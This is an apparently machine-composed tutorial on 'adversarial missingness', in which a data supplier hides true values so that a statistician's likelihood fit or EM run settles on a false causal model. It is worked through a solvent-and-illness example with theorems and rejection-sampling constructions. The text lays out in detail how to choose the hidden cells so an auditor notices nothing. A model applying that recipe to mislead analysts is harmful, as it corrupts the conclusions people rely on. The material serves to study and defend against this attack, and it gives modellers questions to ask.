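# Adversarial missingness: how hiding true data can make a statistician identify the wrong model

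## The analyst's problem: true data, chosen by someone else

Adversarial missingness is the deliberate hiding of true data to make an analyst fit a false model. The attacker neither changes nor adds values, so the analyst sees only correct data and is misled by what is absent. *Deception by Omission* (Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues, 2023) named the idea and studied it as an attack on methods that infer cause and effect from data. The topic combines the statistics of missing data with research on data poisoning, a branch of computer security. Since the 1970s, statisticians have studied when an analyst can safely ignore the reasons for gaps. Data poisoning research deals with attackers who corrupt the data a model learns from, usually by changing records or inserting false ones.

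Missing values are a good way to hide an attack because almost every dataset has them, and an analyst who rejected all incomplete data would have little left to analyse. Stef van Buuren's textbook section *1.3 Ad-hoc solutions* cites an estimate that, on average, more than half the records in political science datasets are incomplete, with some studies above 90%.

### Supplier, modeller and auditor

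Suppose a manufacturer has records of whether each worker handled a certain solvent and whether they later fell ill. A university statistician asks for the records to find out whether the solvent causes the illness. The manufacturer is the supplier of the data, and the statistician is the modeller, who fits a model to whatever the supplier provides. If the supplier hides values to steer the result, it is an adversary. An auditor, such as a regulator with its own small survey, may also check the fitted model against independent data.

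A dishonest supplier could often simply change the figures, but the measuring device may have attached a digital signature to each record. Anyone can check this code, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid one for a changed record without the device's secret key. A supplier who passes on signed records therefore can't edit them or invent new ones. Koyuncu and colleagues also point to medical records and long-running studies, where a later check may expose a changed value. A blank is much easier to explain away. In a follow-up, *Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies Using Adversarial Missingness Attacks* (2026), Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues add that hiding values preserves the regularities of the true data, which a careless forger might break. Their example is the rule that women must have a prostate-specific antigen level of zero.

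Whether the supplier can hide individual values depends on what the signature covers. An ordinary signature over a whole row no longer verifies once a field is removed, so the supplier can withhold the row but not a single cell. If the device signs each value separately, the supplier can withhold any cell. Neither method shows that the supplier delivered everything it had. That requires other safeguards, such as committing in advance to the full set of records.

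### Masks and mechanisms

For each row, the mask records which entries the modeller can see (1) and which the supplier has hidden (0). Three workers might look like this, with 1 for yes and 0 for no in the data columns:

| Worker | Solvent, illness (true) | Mask | What the modeller receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, blank |
| Second | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Third | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

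Some books reverse the coding: Enders (2022), in *Introduction to Missing Data*, writes 1 for a missing value.

The missingness mechanism is the probability of each mask given the full row of true values. For example, the manufacturer might blank the illness with probability 0.6 if a worker handled the solvent and fell ill, and otherwise show everything. Attackers design a mechanism instead of choosing cells individually because a table with N rows and d columns has 2^(Nd) possible patterns of gaps, as Koyuncu and colleagues (2026) point out, which is too many to search. With a mechanism, the attacker only has to choose a modest set of probabilities and then use them to draw a mask for each row.

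*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) introduced the basis for the standard classification of missing-data mechanisms. It set out conditions under which an analyst may ignore the process that causes the gaps. The classification now has three classes, which van Buuren illustrates with a weighing scale in *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*.

- Missing completely at random (MCAR): the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the data. The scale's batteries run out, and some weights go unrecorded through bad luck.
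- Missing at random (MAR): the chance of a gap depends only on values that the analyst can see. The scale fails more often on soft surfaces, but somebody wrote down the surface each time.
- Missing not at random (MNAR): the chance of a gap depends on the hidden values themselves, even after taking the visible ones into account. The scale fails more often under heavy objects, so the missing weights tend to be the large ones.

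The name "missing at random" (MAR) is misleading, since a MAR process can be systematic. When several columns have gaps, the condition applies to each mask separately. Enders gives an example with three variables. In rows where only the third is missing, its absence may depend on the first two. In rows where the first and third are both missing, that pattern may depend only on the second. It is hard to think of an everyday process that would follow such rules exactly.

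Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, note that Rubin's paper does not mention MCAR and instead pairs MAR with a condition called "observed at random". Rubin's MAR also concerned only the mask that occurred, whereas most later authors mean every mask that could have occurred. This report uses the later sense. Seaman and colleagues stress that, in either sense, the definition describes the missingness model that the analyst hypothesises, which need not be the true process. An analyst who assumes MAR is therefore making an assumption about how the supplier behaved.

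The manufacturer's rule is MNAR because whether the illness is visible depends partly on the illness itself. But deliberate gaps can be harmless. Some survey designers skip questions for randomly chosen respondents to save time or money, and Enders explains that this cannot introduce bias.

### What a modeller does with the gaps

The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the data, as a function of the model's parameters. The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of parameter values that makes this probability largest. When some entries are missing, the modeller can use the observed-data likelihood, which is the probability of the visible entries alone, with the hidden ones summed or integrated out.

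We can compare two models on the three workers' data. In the linked model, half of all workers handle the solvent, and 80% of them fall ill, compared with 20% of the rest. In the unlinked model, each of the four combinations of solvent handling and illness has probability 0.25. With every value visible, the linked model gives the three rows a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.016, slightly higher than the unlinked model's 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.0156. If someone hides whether the first worker fell ill, both models give that row a probability of 0.5, because only the solvent entry remains. The linked model's total is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02 and the unlinked model's is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.031, so hiding one value has reversed the ranking. Three rows are too few to show anything about solvents, but the calculation works the same way with three million.

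Why would anyone use a calculation that is so easily upset? Because under MAR it is sound. Write $x_o$ for the visible part of a row, $x_h$ for the hidden part and $m$ for the mask. Let $f_\theta$ be the model's probability for the full row and $g$ the missingness mechanism. The probability of everything the modeller can see, including the pattern of gaps, is

$$\int f_\theta(x_o, x_h)\, g(m \mid x_o, x_h)\, dx_h.$$

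Under MAR, $g$ does not depend on $x_h$, so it comes outside the integral as a constant factor. This leaves the observed-data likelihood, which peaks at the same $\theta$ with or without that factor. This is the core of Rubin's result for likelihood methods, which also requires the parameters of the mechanism to be distinct from $\theta$, meaning that the value of one places no restriction on the other. Under MNAR, $g$ stays inside the integral and gives some hidden values more weight than others, so a modeller who drops it maximises a different function.

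Many analysts do not maximise this likelihood at all. They first make the table rectangular, in one of four common ways.

Complete-case analysis discards every row with a missing value. It is the default in SPSS, SAS and Stata, and under MCAR it gives unbiased estimates of means and regression coefficients.

Mean imputation replaces each missing value with the average of the observed values in that column. This reduces the column's spread and distorts its relationships with other columns. In *1.3 Ad-hoc solutions*, van Buuren applies it to daily air-quality readings. The standard deviation of ozone falls from 33 to 28.7, and its correlation with solar radiation falls from 0.35 to 0.30.

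Regression imputation predicts each missing value from the other columns. The filled-in points lie exactly on the fitted line, so relationships look stronger than they are. With this method, the same correlation rises to 0.39.

Multiple imputation draws several plausible values for each gap, producing several completed datasets. The modeller analyses each one and pools the results. Van Buuren explains in *1.4 Multiple imputation in a nutshell* that the pooled variance includes how much the estimates differ between datasets, so the standard errors reflect uncertainty about the missing values.

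Modern methods, including multiple imputation, generally assume that data are missing at random (MAR). Complete-case analysis, which deletes rows with missing values, usually requires a stronger assumption. An adversary who expects the modeller to use it may therefore succeed by hiding values based only on observed data, without a missing-not-at-random (MNAR) rule.

### What the adversary wants

Identifying a model here means choosing both its structure and its parameters. The structure determines which effects exist, such as whether the solvent affects the illness at all, or whether a regression coefficient is zero. The parameters are the sizes of those effects. If an adversary moves a coefficient from 0.8 to 0.7, the analyst slightly misjudges the size of an effect, but if the adversary gets it set to zero, the analyst concludes that there is no effect.

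In causal work the structure is a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no cycles. A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. A distribution is Markov relative to the graph if each variable is independent of everything not downstream of it, given its direct causes. A missing arrow therefore implies a conditional independence that data can provide evidence against.

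KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average log-likelihood per row that an analyst loses by using one distribution to describe data drawn from another. If the linked model is true, an analyst who uses the unlinked one loses 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19, per row.

Koyuncu and colleagues (2023) suppose that the modeller assumes MAR and maximises the observed-data likelihood. The adversary picks a target model, the false model it wants the modeller to accept, together with a missingness mechanism. It has four aims:

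1. The target model has the chosen structure, meaning it is Markov relative to the adversary's graph. Typically this is the true graph with an arrow deleted.
2. The target model is close to the truth: the KL divergence from the true distribution to the target is at most some bound β. This is meant to get past the auditor.
3. There are few gaps. The expected share of hidden entries stays below a bound γ, so that the modeller does not reject the dataset as too incomplete.
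4. The attack succeeds in the fit. The model that the modeller ends up with has the adversary's graph and is close in KL divergence to the target.

An adversary who only wants to spoil the analysis could settle for less, and make the learned structure wrong in any way at all.

These aims conflict, and the second limits what an adversary can delete unnoticed. Erasing the solvent's effect in the example creates an expected log-likelihood gap of 0.19 per row between the true model and the adversary's. An auditor with 100 complete, independent rows should therefore expect a gap of about 19, which is a likelihood ratio of more than a hundred million to one. If the true effect were weaker, with 55% of exposed workers falling ill against 45% of the rest, the gap would be about 0.005 per row. Over the same 100 rows the expected gap would be 0.5, too small to tell the two models apart, even though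 a ten-point difference in the risk of illness matters. The arrows most exposed to this attack are therefore the weak or moderate ones, and many disputed findings are about effects of that size.

To make the problem tractable, Koyuncu and colleagues split it in two. The adversary first finds the model closest to the truth among those with the chosen graph. It then looks for a missingness mechanism that leads the modeller to that target, with a penalty for each value hidden. The researchers prove that, under suitable conditions, the target becomes a global maximum of the modeller's objective. A competent adversary will also have arranged for a low rate of missing data and a respectable score from the auditor, so neither should reassure the modeller much.

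In ordinary regression, the attacker's corresponding goal is to make a coefficient look like zero. Koyuncu and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful when the coefficient's average p-value exceeds 0.05. That result shows only that the modeller failed to detect an effect. Modellers often go on to conclude that there is no effect, but that mistake is their own.

### What to establish before fitting anything

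*Exploiting the Data Gap* (2024) points out that an analyst generally cannot learn the missingness mechanism from the data. The analyst has to find out about it from contracts, access logs and the people who handled the records, ideally before fitting the first model.

- Who could have hidden values? This means everyone who handled the data between measurement and delivery, and especially anyone who gains from a particular answer. If the dataset merges several sources, the question applies to each of them.
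- Which columns could they blank? Koyuncu and colleagues (2026) found in practice that masking at most two carefully chosen columns was enough. The overall rate of missing data can therefore mislead. In a table of thirty columns, hiding a tenth of one column removes only a third of one percent of the entries. It makes more sense to look at gaps in the variables that the research question is about.
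- What had they seen when they decided? Someone who fixed a random schedule of gaps before any measurement took place cannot have made them depend on the results. Someone who blanked illness records knowing only the solvent column, and left that column intact, has produced MAR data. Someone with the finished table in front of them could have used any mechanism at all. Of the five this is probably the most informative, and dated logs can sometimes settle it.
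- What share of the rows did they control? The 2026 experiments cover suppliers with access to anything from 25% to 100% of the rows. A modeller who knows which rows came from which source can also fit the model without the suspect ones and compare.
- What did they know about the planned analysis? In what the 2026 paper calls a white-box setting, the adversary knows both the form of the model and how the modeller will handle gaps. In a black-box setting it knows neither. A published analysis plan gives this information away, and so may a research group's earlier papers or the default settings of its software. Keeping the plan private until the data arrive should help somewhat, but some attacks built for one way of handling gaps also worked against another.

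## How hiding true values moves the peak of the likelihood

Suppose the manufacturer holds 1,000 records whose proportions exactly match the linked model. Let X be whether a worker handled the solvent and Y whether the worker fell ill. Both are yes in 400 records, both are no in 400, and each of the two mixed pairs appears in 100, so the correlation between X and Y is 0.6. The manufacturer hides Y in 300 of the yes-yes records and 300 of the no-no records. This removes 600 of the 2,000 entries, or 30%, and all the remaining entries are true.

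| X, Y (true) | Rows | Rows with Y hidden | Complete rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| yes, no | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| no, yes | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| no, no | 400 | 300 | 100 |

The modeller gets 400 complete rows in which X and Y are unrelated, and 600 rows that show X alone.

### The sums on 1,000 records

It is easier to work with the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the likelihood, because each row then simply adds a term. The true model gives probability 0.4 to each matching pair and 0.1 to each mixed pair. Independence gives 0.25 to all four. On the full data the totals are

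$$\text{true model: } 800\ln 0.4 + 200\ln 0.1 \approx -1193.5, \qquad \text{independence: } 1000\ln 0.25 \approx -1386.3,$$

so the true model leads by about 193. On the visible data, both models give probability 0.5 to each of the 600 rows that show only X, and the totals become

$$\text{true model: } 200\ln 0.4 + 200\ln 0.1 + 600\ln 0.5 \approx -1059.7,$$

$$\text{independence: } 400\ln 0.25 + 600\ln 0.5 \approx -970.4.$$

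Now the true model trails by about 89.

The likelihood peaks exactly at independence. Because X is never missing, the likelihood splits into a factor for X, which uses all 1,000 rows, and a factor for Y given X, which uses the 400 complete rows. Half of the 1,000 rows have X = yes, so the best estimate of P(X = yes) is 0.5. Among the complete rows, Y is yes in 100 of the 200 with X = yes and in 100 of the 200 with X = no, so the best estimate of P(Y = yes) is 0.5 whatever X is.

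The share of yes answers in each column has not changed. X still has 500 in 1,000. Y has 200 in 400, the same share as the true 500 in 1,000. Somebody who knew from another source that half the workers fell ill would see no discrepancy.

The statistician is misled by which values the manufacturer hides, rather than how many. If the manufacturer had hidden 600 values of Y at random, the complete rows would have held about 160 of each matching pair and 40 of each mixed pair, and the true model's log-likelihood would still have been about 77 higher than the wrong model's.

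A small formula shows what does matter. The odds ratio is the odds of illness among workers who handled the solvent, divided by the odds among the rest. Here it is 4 divided by 1/4, or 16. Write $s$ for the chance that Y stays visible, with the values of X and Y as subscripts (y for yes, n for no). The odds ratio that the modeller fits is the true one multiplied by

$$\frac{s_{yy}\,s_{nn}}{s_{yn}\,s_{ny}}.$$

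The manufacturer left Y visible in a quarter of the matching pairs and in all of the mixed ones, so the factor is 1/16, which cancels the 16. If the chance of hiding Y depended only on Y, the factor would be 1. Such a rule can distort the overall rate of illness, but erasing the link with the solvent requires a rule that depends on X and Y together.

Hiding Y in 375 of the yes-yes rows and nowhere else also produces independence, and it removes fewer entries, under 19% of the total. But the visible rate of illness then falls to 125 in 625, or 20%, and anyone who knows the true rate will notice. The original scheme hides 225 more values to keep that rate at 50%.

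### The general theorem

The same thing can happen with any number of variables and any kind of model. Let $f_\theta^m(x_o)$ be the model's probability for the entries that mask $m$ shows. Let $p_m(x_o)$ be the distribution that those entries actually follow among rows with that mask, and $q(m)$ the share of such rows among all rows that show anything. With unlimited data, a modeller who assumes MAR maximises

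$$J(\theta) = \sum_{m \neq 0} q(m)\, \mathbb{E}_{x_o \sim p_m}\!\left[\ln f_\theta^m(x_o)\right].$$

This is the average log-likelihood of a row, taken first within each mask and then over masks. Completely blank rows contribute zero, because every model gives probability 1 to an empty observation.

We can rewrite this as a constant minus $\sum q(m)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, f_\theta^m)$. Maximising the likelihood therefore means finding the model that is closest, on average over masks, to the data each mask leaves visible. The distribution of the full rows affects this expression only through the data the supplier disclosed.

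Koyuncu and colleagues (2023) use this to prove their main result. Let $\alpha$ be the parameters of the target model. Suppose that under every mask that shows anything, the visible entries follow the target model's distribution, so that $p_m = f_\alpha^m$. Then for any rival $\theta$,

$$J(\alpha) - J(\theta) = \sum_{m \neq 0} q(m)\, \mathbb{E}_{x_o \sim f_\alpha^m}\!\left[\ln \frac{f_\alpha^m(x_o)}{f_\theta^m(x_o)}\right] = \sum_{m \neq 0} q(m)\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(f_\alpha^m \,\|\, f_\theta^m\right) \ge 0.$$

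The first step replaces the actual distribution with the target's, which the condition allows. This leaves a KL divergence for each mask, weighted by how often the mask occurs. A KL divergence is never negative, because $\ln t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$. If we set $t = f_\theta^m / f_\alpha^m$ and average over the target's distribution, the mean of $\ln t$ is at most $1 - 1 = 0$, and the divergence is minus that mean. So no model, including the true one, can have a higher expected log-likelihood than the target.

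The 1,000 records satisfy the condition. In the 400 complete rows, the four pairs are equally common, as independence requires. The other 600 rows show only X, which is yes in half of them. The true model matches the X-only rows perfectly but loses 0.223 in log-likelihood per complete row. Over 400 complete rows, this again gives a deficit of 89.

With the true parameters in place of $\alpha$, the proof becomes the textbook argument that maximum likelihood works when data are missing completely at random. Under the attack, the usual guarantee still holds, but for the wrong distribution. The theorem doesn't require the target to be close to the truth. Closeness matters only for keeping the number of missing values low and getting past the auditor. Koyuncu and colleagues construct a mechanism that meets the condition using a form of rejection sampling, a standard way to turn draws from one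 distribution into draws from another.

An adversary who only partly meets the condition still distorts the estimate. If the manufacturer hid Y in 150 rows of each matching pair instead of 300, the complete rows would include 250 of each matching pair and 100 of each mixed one. The fitted correlation would be about 0.43, which is wrong but not zero.

All of this applies to a modeller who maximises the observed-data likelihood. *Exploiting the Data Gap* notes that attacks designed for such a modeller are of limited use against one who handles missing data differently.

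### Which of Rubin's conditions fails

The attack arguably breaks both of Rubin's conditions for ignoring the mechanism, MAR and distinct parameters, but only the failure of MAR moves the peak. The parameters are linked because the manufacturer hid 75% of the matching pairs on the basis that they were four times as common as the mixed ones, so the hiding rate depends on the association that the modeller wants to estimate. *Parametric MMD Estimation with Missing Values* (Chérief-Abdellatif and Näf, 2025) states that the estimate still converges to the truth without distinct parameters, as long as the data are MAR and the model is correct. The modeller only loses some precision.

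MAR keeps the peak of the likelihood at the truth even if the visible entries look different from the full data. Kremling, Näf and Lederer (2026) point out in *Generative Modeling under Non-Monotone MAR Missingness via Approximate Wasserstein Gradient Flows* that MAR allows the distribution of the visible entries to shift from one mask to another. Suppose the manufacturer hid Y for a random 80% of the workers who handled the solvent and for nobody else. The complete rows would then show illness in about 180 of 600 workers, or 30%, when the true rate is 50%. But the likelihood would still peak at the correct illness rates, which are 80% among exposed workers (estimated from the 100 who remain), 20% among the others, and 50% overall.

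Chérief-Abdellatif and Näf (2026), in *Asymptotics of Nonparametric Estimation under general non-monotone MAR missingness*, give a short derivation that shows where MAR comes in. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters and $g$ the mechanism, as before. Apart from a positive constant, a rival's lead over the truth is

$$\sum_m \int \ln\frac{f_\theta^m(x_o)}{f_{\theta^*}^m(x_o)}\; f_{\theta^*}(x)\, g(m \mid x)\, dx.$$

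Under MAR, $g(m \mid x)$ depends only on the visible entries, so we can integrate the hidden ones out of $f_{\theta^*}(x)$ and are left with $f_{\theta^*}^m(x_o)$. Using $\ln t \le t - 1$ once more, the lead is at most

$$\sum_m \int \left[f_\theta^m(x_o) - f_{\theta^*}^m(x_o)\right] g(m \mid x_o)\, dx_o = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

Each 1 appears because, for any given row, the probabilities of all the masks add up to one.

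With the manufacturer's original rule, the derivation fails at the integration step. In a row with X = yes, the mask that shows X and hides Y has probability 0.75 if Y is yes and 0 if Y is no. So $g$ depends on the hidden value, and we cannot take it outside the integral.

In the general version of the mechanism described by Koyuncu and colleagues, MAR fails only for the mask that hides the whole row. The probability of every other mask depends only on the entries it shows. For a simple version, suppose the manufacturer blanks both X and Y in the same 600 of the 1,000 records. The probability of showing a complete row then depends only on the values visible in that row, and MAR fails only among the blank rows, which the modeller's likelihood leaves out. The 400 complete rows are the same as before, so the independence model still leads by 89.

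Blank rows contribute nothing to the likelihood, but they break the last step of the derivation, which needs the probabilities of the masks that show something to add up to one. They now add up to the row's chance of appearing at all, which differs from row to row, so putting more probability on the rows that tend to appear raises a model's likelihood. The independence model puts half its probability on mixed pairs, which the manufacturer always shows, whereas the true model puts only a fifth there.

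Inferences can still be correct when Rubin's conditions fail. Rubin described them as the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the mechanism *always* leads to correct inferences, and many MNAR processes do only slight damage. For instance, hiding Y according to its own value did not change the odds ratio. But an adversary can search the possible mechanisms for a harmful one, so experience with accidentally missing data offers little reassurance.

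A modeller who knew the rule could put $g$ back into the likelihood. With the original scheme, the true model would then lead by 193, exactly as it does on the full data, because only matching pairs ever lose their Y and anyone who knows the rule can work out each missing value.

### Why more records do not help

Collecting more data does not shrink this error. Chérief-Abdellatif and Näf's 2025 paper sets out a theorem by Golden and colleagues (2019) that covers any missingness mechanism, MAR or not. Under regularity conditions, the estimate that ignores the mechanism converges to the parameters with the smallest average KL divergence over masks. If the adversary has met the condition above, and no other parameters fit equally well, those are the target's parameters. The theorem also shows that, in large samples, the estimate is approximately normally distributed around that limit, with a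 spread inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records.

The modeller's confidence interval therefore narrows around the wrong value as records are added. With 1,000 records, the estimated difference in illness risk between exposed and unexposed workers is zero, with a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.10, while the true difference is 0.60. With 100,000 records in the same proportions, the interval would run from about −0.01 to 0.01, and the false model's lead would be around 8,900.

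If anything, a large dataset helps the adversary. The theorem on the global maximum is about expectations, and Koyuncu and colleagues say its guarantee applies when the modeller can evaluate them. In a small dataset, the randomly drawn masks may miss their intended proportions, and the fit may miss the adversary's target. These deviations average out as the number of records grows.

### When several models tie for the highest peak

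The theorem shows that no model has a higher likelihood than the target, but it doesn't rule out ties. A rival ties with the target exactly when the two agree on the visible entries under every mask that occurs. If some share of the target's rows appears in full, whatever their values, then one of those masks hides nothing. A rival that ties must then match the target's whole distribution, so only the target maximizes the likelihood.

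Different models can tie in likelihood when two variables are never visible in the same row. Suppose the supplier randomly chooses 500 of the 1,000 rows in which to reveal only X, and reveals only Y in the other 500. Half the visible values in each column are yes. Any model in which X and Y are each yes half the time gives this data the same log-likelihood, 1000 ln 0.5, or about −693, whether the correlation between them is −1, 1 or anything in between. The true model therefore ties with one in which X and Y are independent and one in which the solvent prevents the illness. The data are MCAR because the masks don't depend on the values of either variable, but the likelihood still can't identify the right model.

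Kremling and colleagues give conditions that rule this out. If the data are MAR and every possible row has a positive chance of appearing in full, then the true distribution is the unique minimiser of the average KL divergence, even when the analyst considers every distribution and not just a parametric family. They add that the result fails if either condition does. A family with more structure may not need complete rows. A multivariate normal distribution, for example, depends only on means, variances and covariances, so it is enough for each pair of columns to appear together in some rows.

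When models tie on likelihood, something other than the data decides which one the modeller reports. It may be the software's starting point, or a penalty on complicated graphs, which many structure-learning methods include. Such a penalty would favour a model without the arrow from X to Y, so an adversary who wants that arrow gone could remove it just by making sure no row shows both X and Y.

A graph with an arrow of strength zero describes the same distribution as the graph without that arrow, so the two graphs have the same likelihood. When the attack succeeds, the likelihood peaks where the arrow's strength is zero, and the modeller still needs a penalty, a cut-off or a significance test to delete the arrow from the graph.

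### Fitting by expectation-maximisation

The theorem locates the highest peak of the likelihood, but the modeller's software still has to find it. When data are missing, the standard tool is expectation-maximisation (EM), which starts from a guess at the parameters and repeats two steps. The expectation step uses the current guess to estimate the hidden entries. The maximisation step refits the model as if those estimates were data. No round can lower the likelihood, and EM continues until the likelihood stops rising.

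We can follow this by hand on the manufacturer's data. Suppose EM starts at the true correlation of 0.6. The current model gives exposed workers an 80% chance of illness, so the expectation step divides the 300 rows that show only X = yes into 240 ill and 60 healthy. Adding the complete rows gives 340 ill and 160 healthy. The counts for unexposed workers are reversed, with 160 ill and 340 healthy, and the refitted correlation is 0.36. Each further round multiplies the correlation by 0.6, the share of rows in which Y is missing. After five rounds it is below 0.05, so EM moves away from the right answer even when it starts there.

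The likelihood in this example has only one peak. *The Algebraic Complexity of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Bivariate Missing Data* (Hoşten and Sullivant, 2007) proves that with two discrete variables and generic counts, the likelihood has exactly one critical point among valid probabilities, a maximum. The log-likelihood is a sum of logarithms of sums of cell probabilities, so it curves downward everywhere.

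Other models can have several peaks, and EM may stop at a lower one. Hoşten and Sullivant also studied pairs of normally distributed variables. In one set of simulations, the variables had a strong negative correlation, and they hid every value below −1 (an MNAR rule). The likelihood had two local maxima in 765 of 1,000 runs. Under a MAR rule, 985 of 1,000 runs had a single real critical point. Hoşten and Sullivant suggest that an analyst who finds more than one local maximum with EM should examine more closely whether MAR is plausible.

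This is a cheap warning sign, but I would not expect it to catch a careful adversary.

When the visible entries match the target model under every mask, the data look just like data drawn from that model with entries missing completely at random. In Hoşten and Sullivant's simulations, the likelihood for such data consistently had a single peak.

Local peaks can also hinder the adversary, since a modeller whose software stops early may never reach the target. Koyuncu and colleagues tested this with MissDAG, an EM-based method for learning causal graphs, using five kinds of starting point, including the true covariance matrix, the table of variances and covariances that defines the model. In a simulation with three variables and 1,000 rows, the attack removed the chosen arrow from every starting point, in all 50 sets of masks. The same amount of random hiding never removed it. On a real dataset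 of 853 protein measurements, starting near the truth also failed to protect the modeller. The attack succeeded in 95% of trials when EM started from the covariance matrix treated as true, and in 70% when it started from random matrices.

Random gaps can also lead to the wrong model, as their simulation with six variables shows. About 70% of rows had both of the relevant columns blank. When the researchers made those gaps at random, MissDAG always kept the arrow if it started from the truth, but always lost it if it started from a diagonal matrix, which treats all the variables as unrelated. The cause could be a local peak, or a stopping rule that stopped EM too soon, because EM moves slowly when much of the data is missing.

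EM can get stuck at a local peak of the likelihood, so modellers usually run it from many starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. This is good practice when no one has deliberately hidden values. After a successful attack, however, the highest peak is at the false model, so a more thorough search makes the modeller more likely to report it.

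## When the visible data look like a sample from the false model

The theorem on the global maximum requires that, under every mask that leaves any entries visible, those entries follow the target model's distribution. This condition is demanding, but a supplier who has only true records can meet it by rejection sampling. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, credit the method to John von Neumann in 1951 and note that it remains popular.

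### Thinning true records

Write $p(x)$ for the true probability of a row and $f_\alpha(x)$ for its probability under the target model. The density ratio is

$$r(x) = \frac{f_\alpha(x)}{p(x)}.$$

A ratio above 1 means that the target model needs more rows of this kind than the truth supplies. Let $C$ be a number at least as large as the ratio for any possible row. The supplier shows each row with probability $r(x)/C$ and blanks it otherwise. The share of all records that have the values $x$ and stay visible is then

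$$p(x)\cdot\frac{r(x)}{C} = \frac{f_\alpha(x)}{C}.$$

The true probability cancels, so the visible rows appear in exactly the target's proportions. Because the target's probabilities add up to one, the supplier shows a fraction $1/C$ of the rows.

For the manufacturer, the target gives each of the four pairs probability 0.25.

| X, Y | True probability | Target probability | Ratio | Chance of showing the row |
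|---|---|---|---|---|
| matching (each) | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| mixed (each) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1 |

The largest ratio is 2.5, so the manufacturer shows 40% of the rows. These are the 400 complete rows from the earlier example, made up of every mixed pair and a quarter of the matching pairs. The manufacturer makes workers who handled the solvent and stayed healthy look more common by hiding other workers, since it cannot create more healthy ones who handled it.

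*Rejection sampling from shape-constrained distributions in sublinear time* (2021) gives a geometric picture of the method. The target is one curve, and $C$ times the true distribution is a second curve that never dips below it. Suppose we scatter points evenly under the upper curve and keep only those that also fall under the lower one. The kept points are spread evenly under the target's curve, so their horizontal positions follow the target. The area between the curves corresponds to the rows that the supplier hides.

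In textbook uses, the person sampling chooses the distribution to draw from and can pick one close to the target. A supplier is stuck with the true distribution and can choose only the target. It also has to estimate $p$ from its own complete table. With four possible pairs, it can count how often each occurs, but with many continuous columns it needs a fitted model, and any errors in that model carry over into the visible data.

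A supplier who isn't sure of the largest ratio can use a larger $C$ and still get the right proportions, but more data will be missing. *Regenerative Rejection Sampling* (2026) explains that a loose bound makes the method reject most of its draws. With $C = 5$, the manufacturer would show only 20% of its rows.

For a given target, no rule can show more complete rows than rejection sampling with the smallest valid $C$. Suppose a rule shows a share $q$ of the rows in full, and these rows follow the target. If $g(x)$ is the chance that the rule shows row $x$ in full, then $p(x)\,g(x) = q\,f_\alpha(x)$. A chance can't exceed 1, so $q \le 1/r(x)$ for every row, and the row with the largest ratio sets the limit. Rejection sampling with the smallest valid $C$ reaches this limit. Showing more complete rows requires a different target, like the one the manufacturer chose when it hid 375 yes-yes rows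 and accepted a visible illness rate of 20%.

When the effect is weak, the manufacturer can show most of the rows. If 55% of exposed workers and 45% of unexposed workers fall ill, the ratios are about 0.91 and 1.11, and the manufacturer can show up to 90% of the rows. If the figures are 99% and 1%, the largest ratio is 50, and the manufacturer can show only 2%. A cautious modeller would probably refuse a dataset with so many rows missing.

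### Partly visible rows

A table in which every row is either complete or empty may look odd. Koyuncu and colleagues (2023) therefore give a general mechanism that also allows partly visible rows. We can describe it as a procedure for each row:

1. The supplier draws a proposed mask $m$ from a fixed lottery, with probability $w(m)$, without looking at the row.
2. It works out the density ratio for only the entries that this mask would show, $r_m(x_o) = f_\alpha^m(x_o)/p^m(x_o)$, where $p^m$ is the true distribution of those entries.
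3. It shows them with probability $r_m(x_o)/C$. Otherwise it blanks the whole row.

The same cancellation happens separately for each mask, so rows with mask $m$ have visible entries distributed as $f_\alpha^m$, as the theorem requires. One value of $C$ works for every mask because the ratio for part of a row is an average of the ratios for the full rows it could have come from, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

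Mask $m$ ends up on a share $w(m)/C$ of the rows. If a row has $d$ columns and the mask shows $|m|$ of them, the expected share of hidden entries is

$$1 - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{m \neq 0} w(m)\,\frac{|m|}{d}.$$

When the lottery always proposes showing the full row, the share of missing entries is $1 - 1/C$, or 60% for the manufacturer. Partial masks may look more natural, but with a common $C$ they increase this share.

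### The nearest false model

The ratio depends on the target. Koyuncu and colleagues target the model nearest to the truth among those with the adversary's graph, and this model has a simple form.

Let $\mathrm{pa}_i$ be the direct causes of variable $i$ in the true graph and $\mathrm{pa}'_i$ its direct causes in the adversary's graph. A model with the adversary's graph is a product of one factor per variable, $f(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}'_i)$. Its KL divergence from the truth is therefore

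$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, f) = \text{constant} - \sum_i \mathbb{E}_p\big[\ln f(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}'_i)\big],$$

where the constant doesn't depend on $f$. We can maximise each expectation by itself, and the inequality $\ln t \le t-1$ shows that the best choice is the true conditional distribution, $p(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}'_i)$. The nearest false model thus gives each variable its true distribution given whichever causes the adversary has left it.

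Suppose that age also affects illness and the manufacturer wants to delete only the arrow from solvent to illness. Under the target, each worker's risk of illness is the true risk for people of that worker's age, averaged over those who did and did not handle the solvent. An auditor who compares illness rates by age therefore finds no discrepancy, and can see one only by looking at age, solvent and illness together.

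In the example without age, the target assigns everyone the overall illness rate of 50%, and the loss is the same 0.19 per row as earlier. No other model without the arrow is harder for the auditor to distinguish from the truth, at least by average log-likelihood.

### Hiding only a few columns

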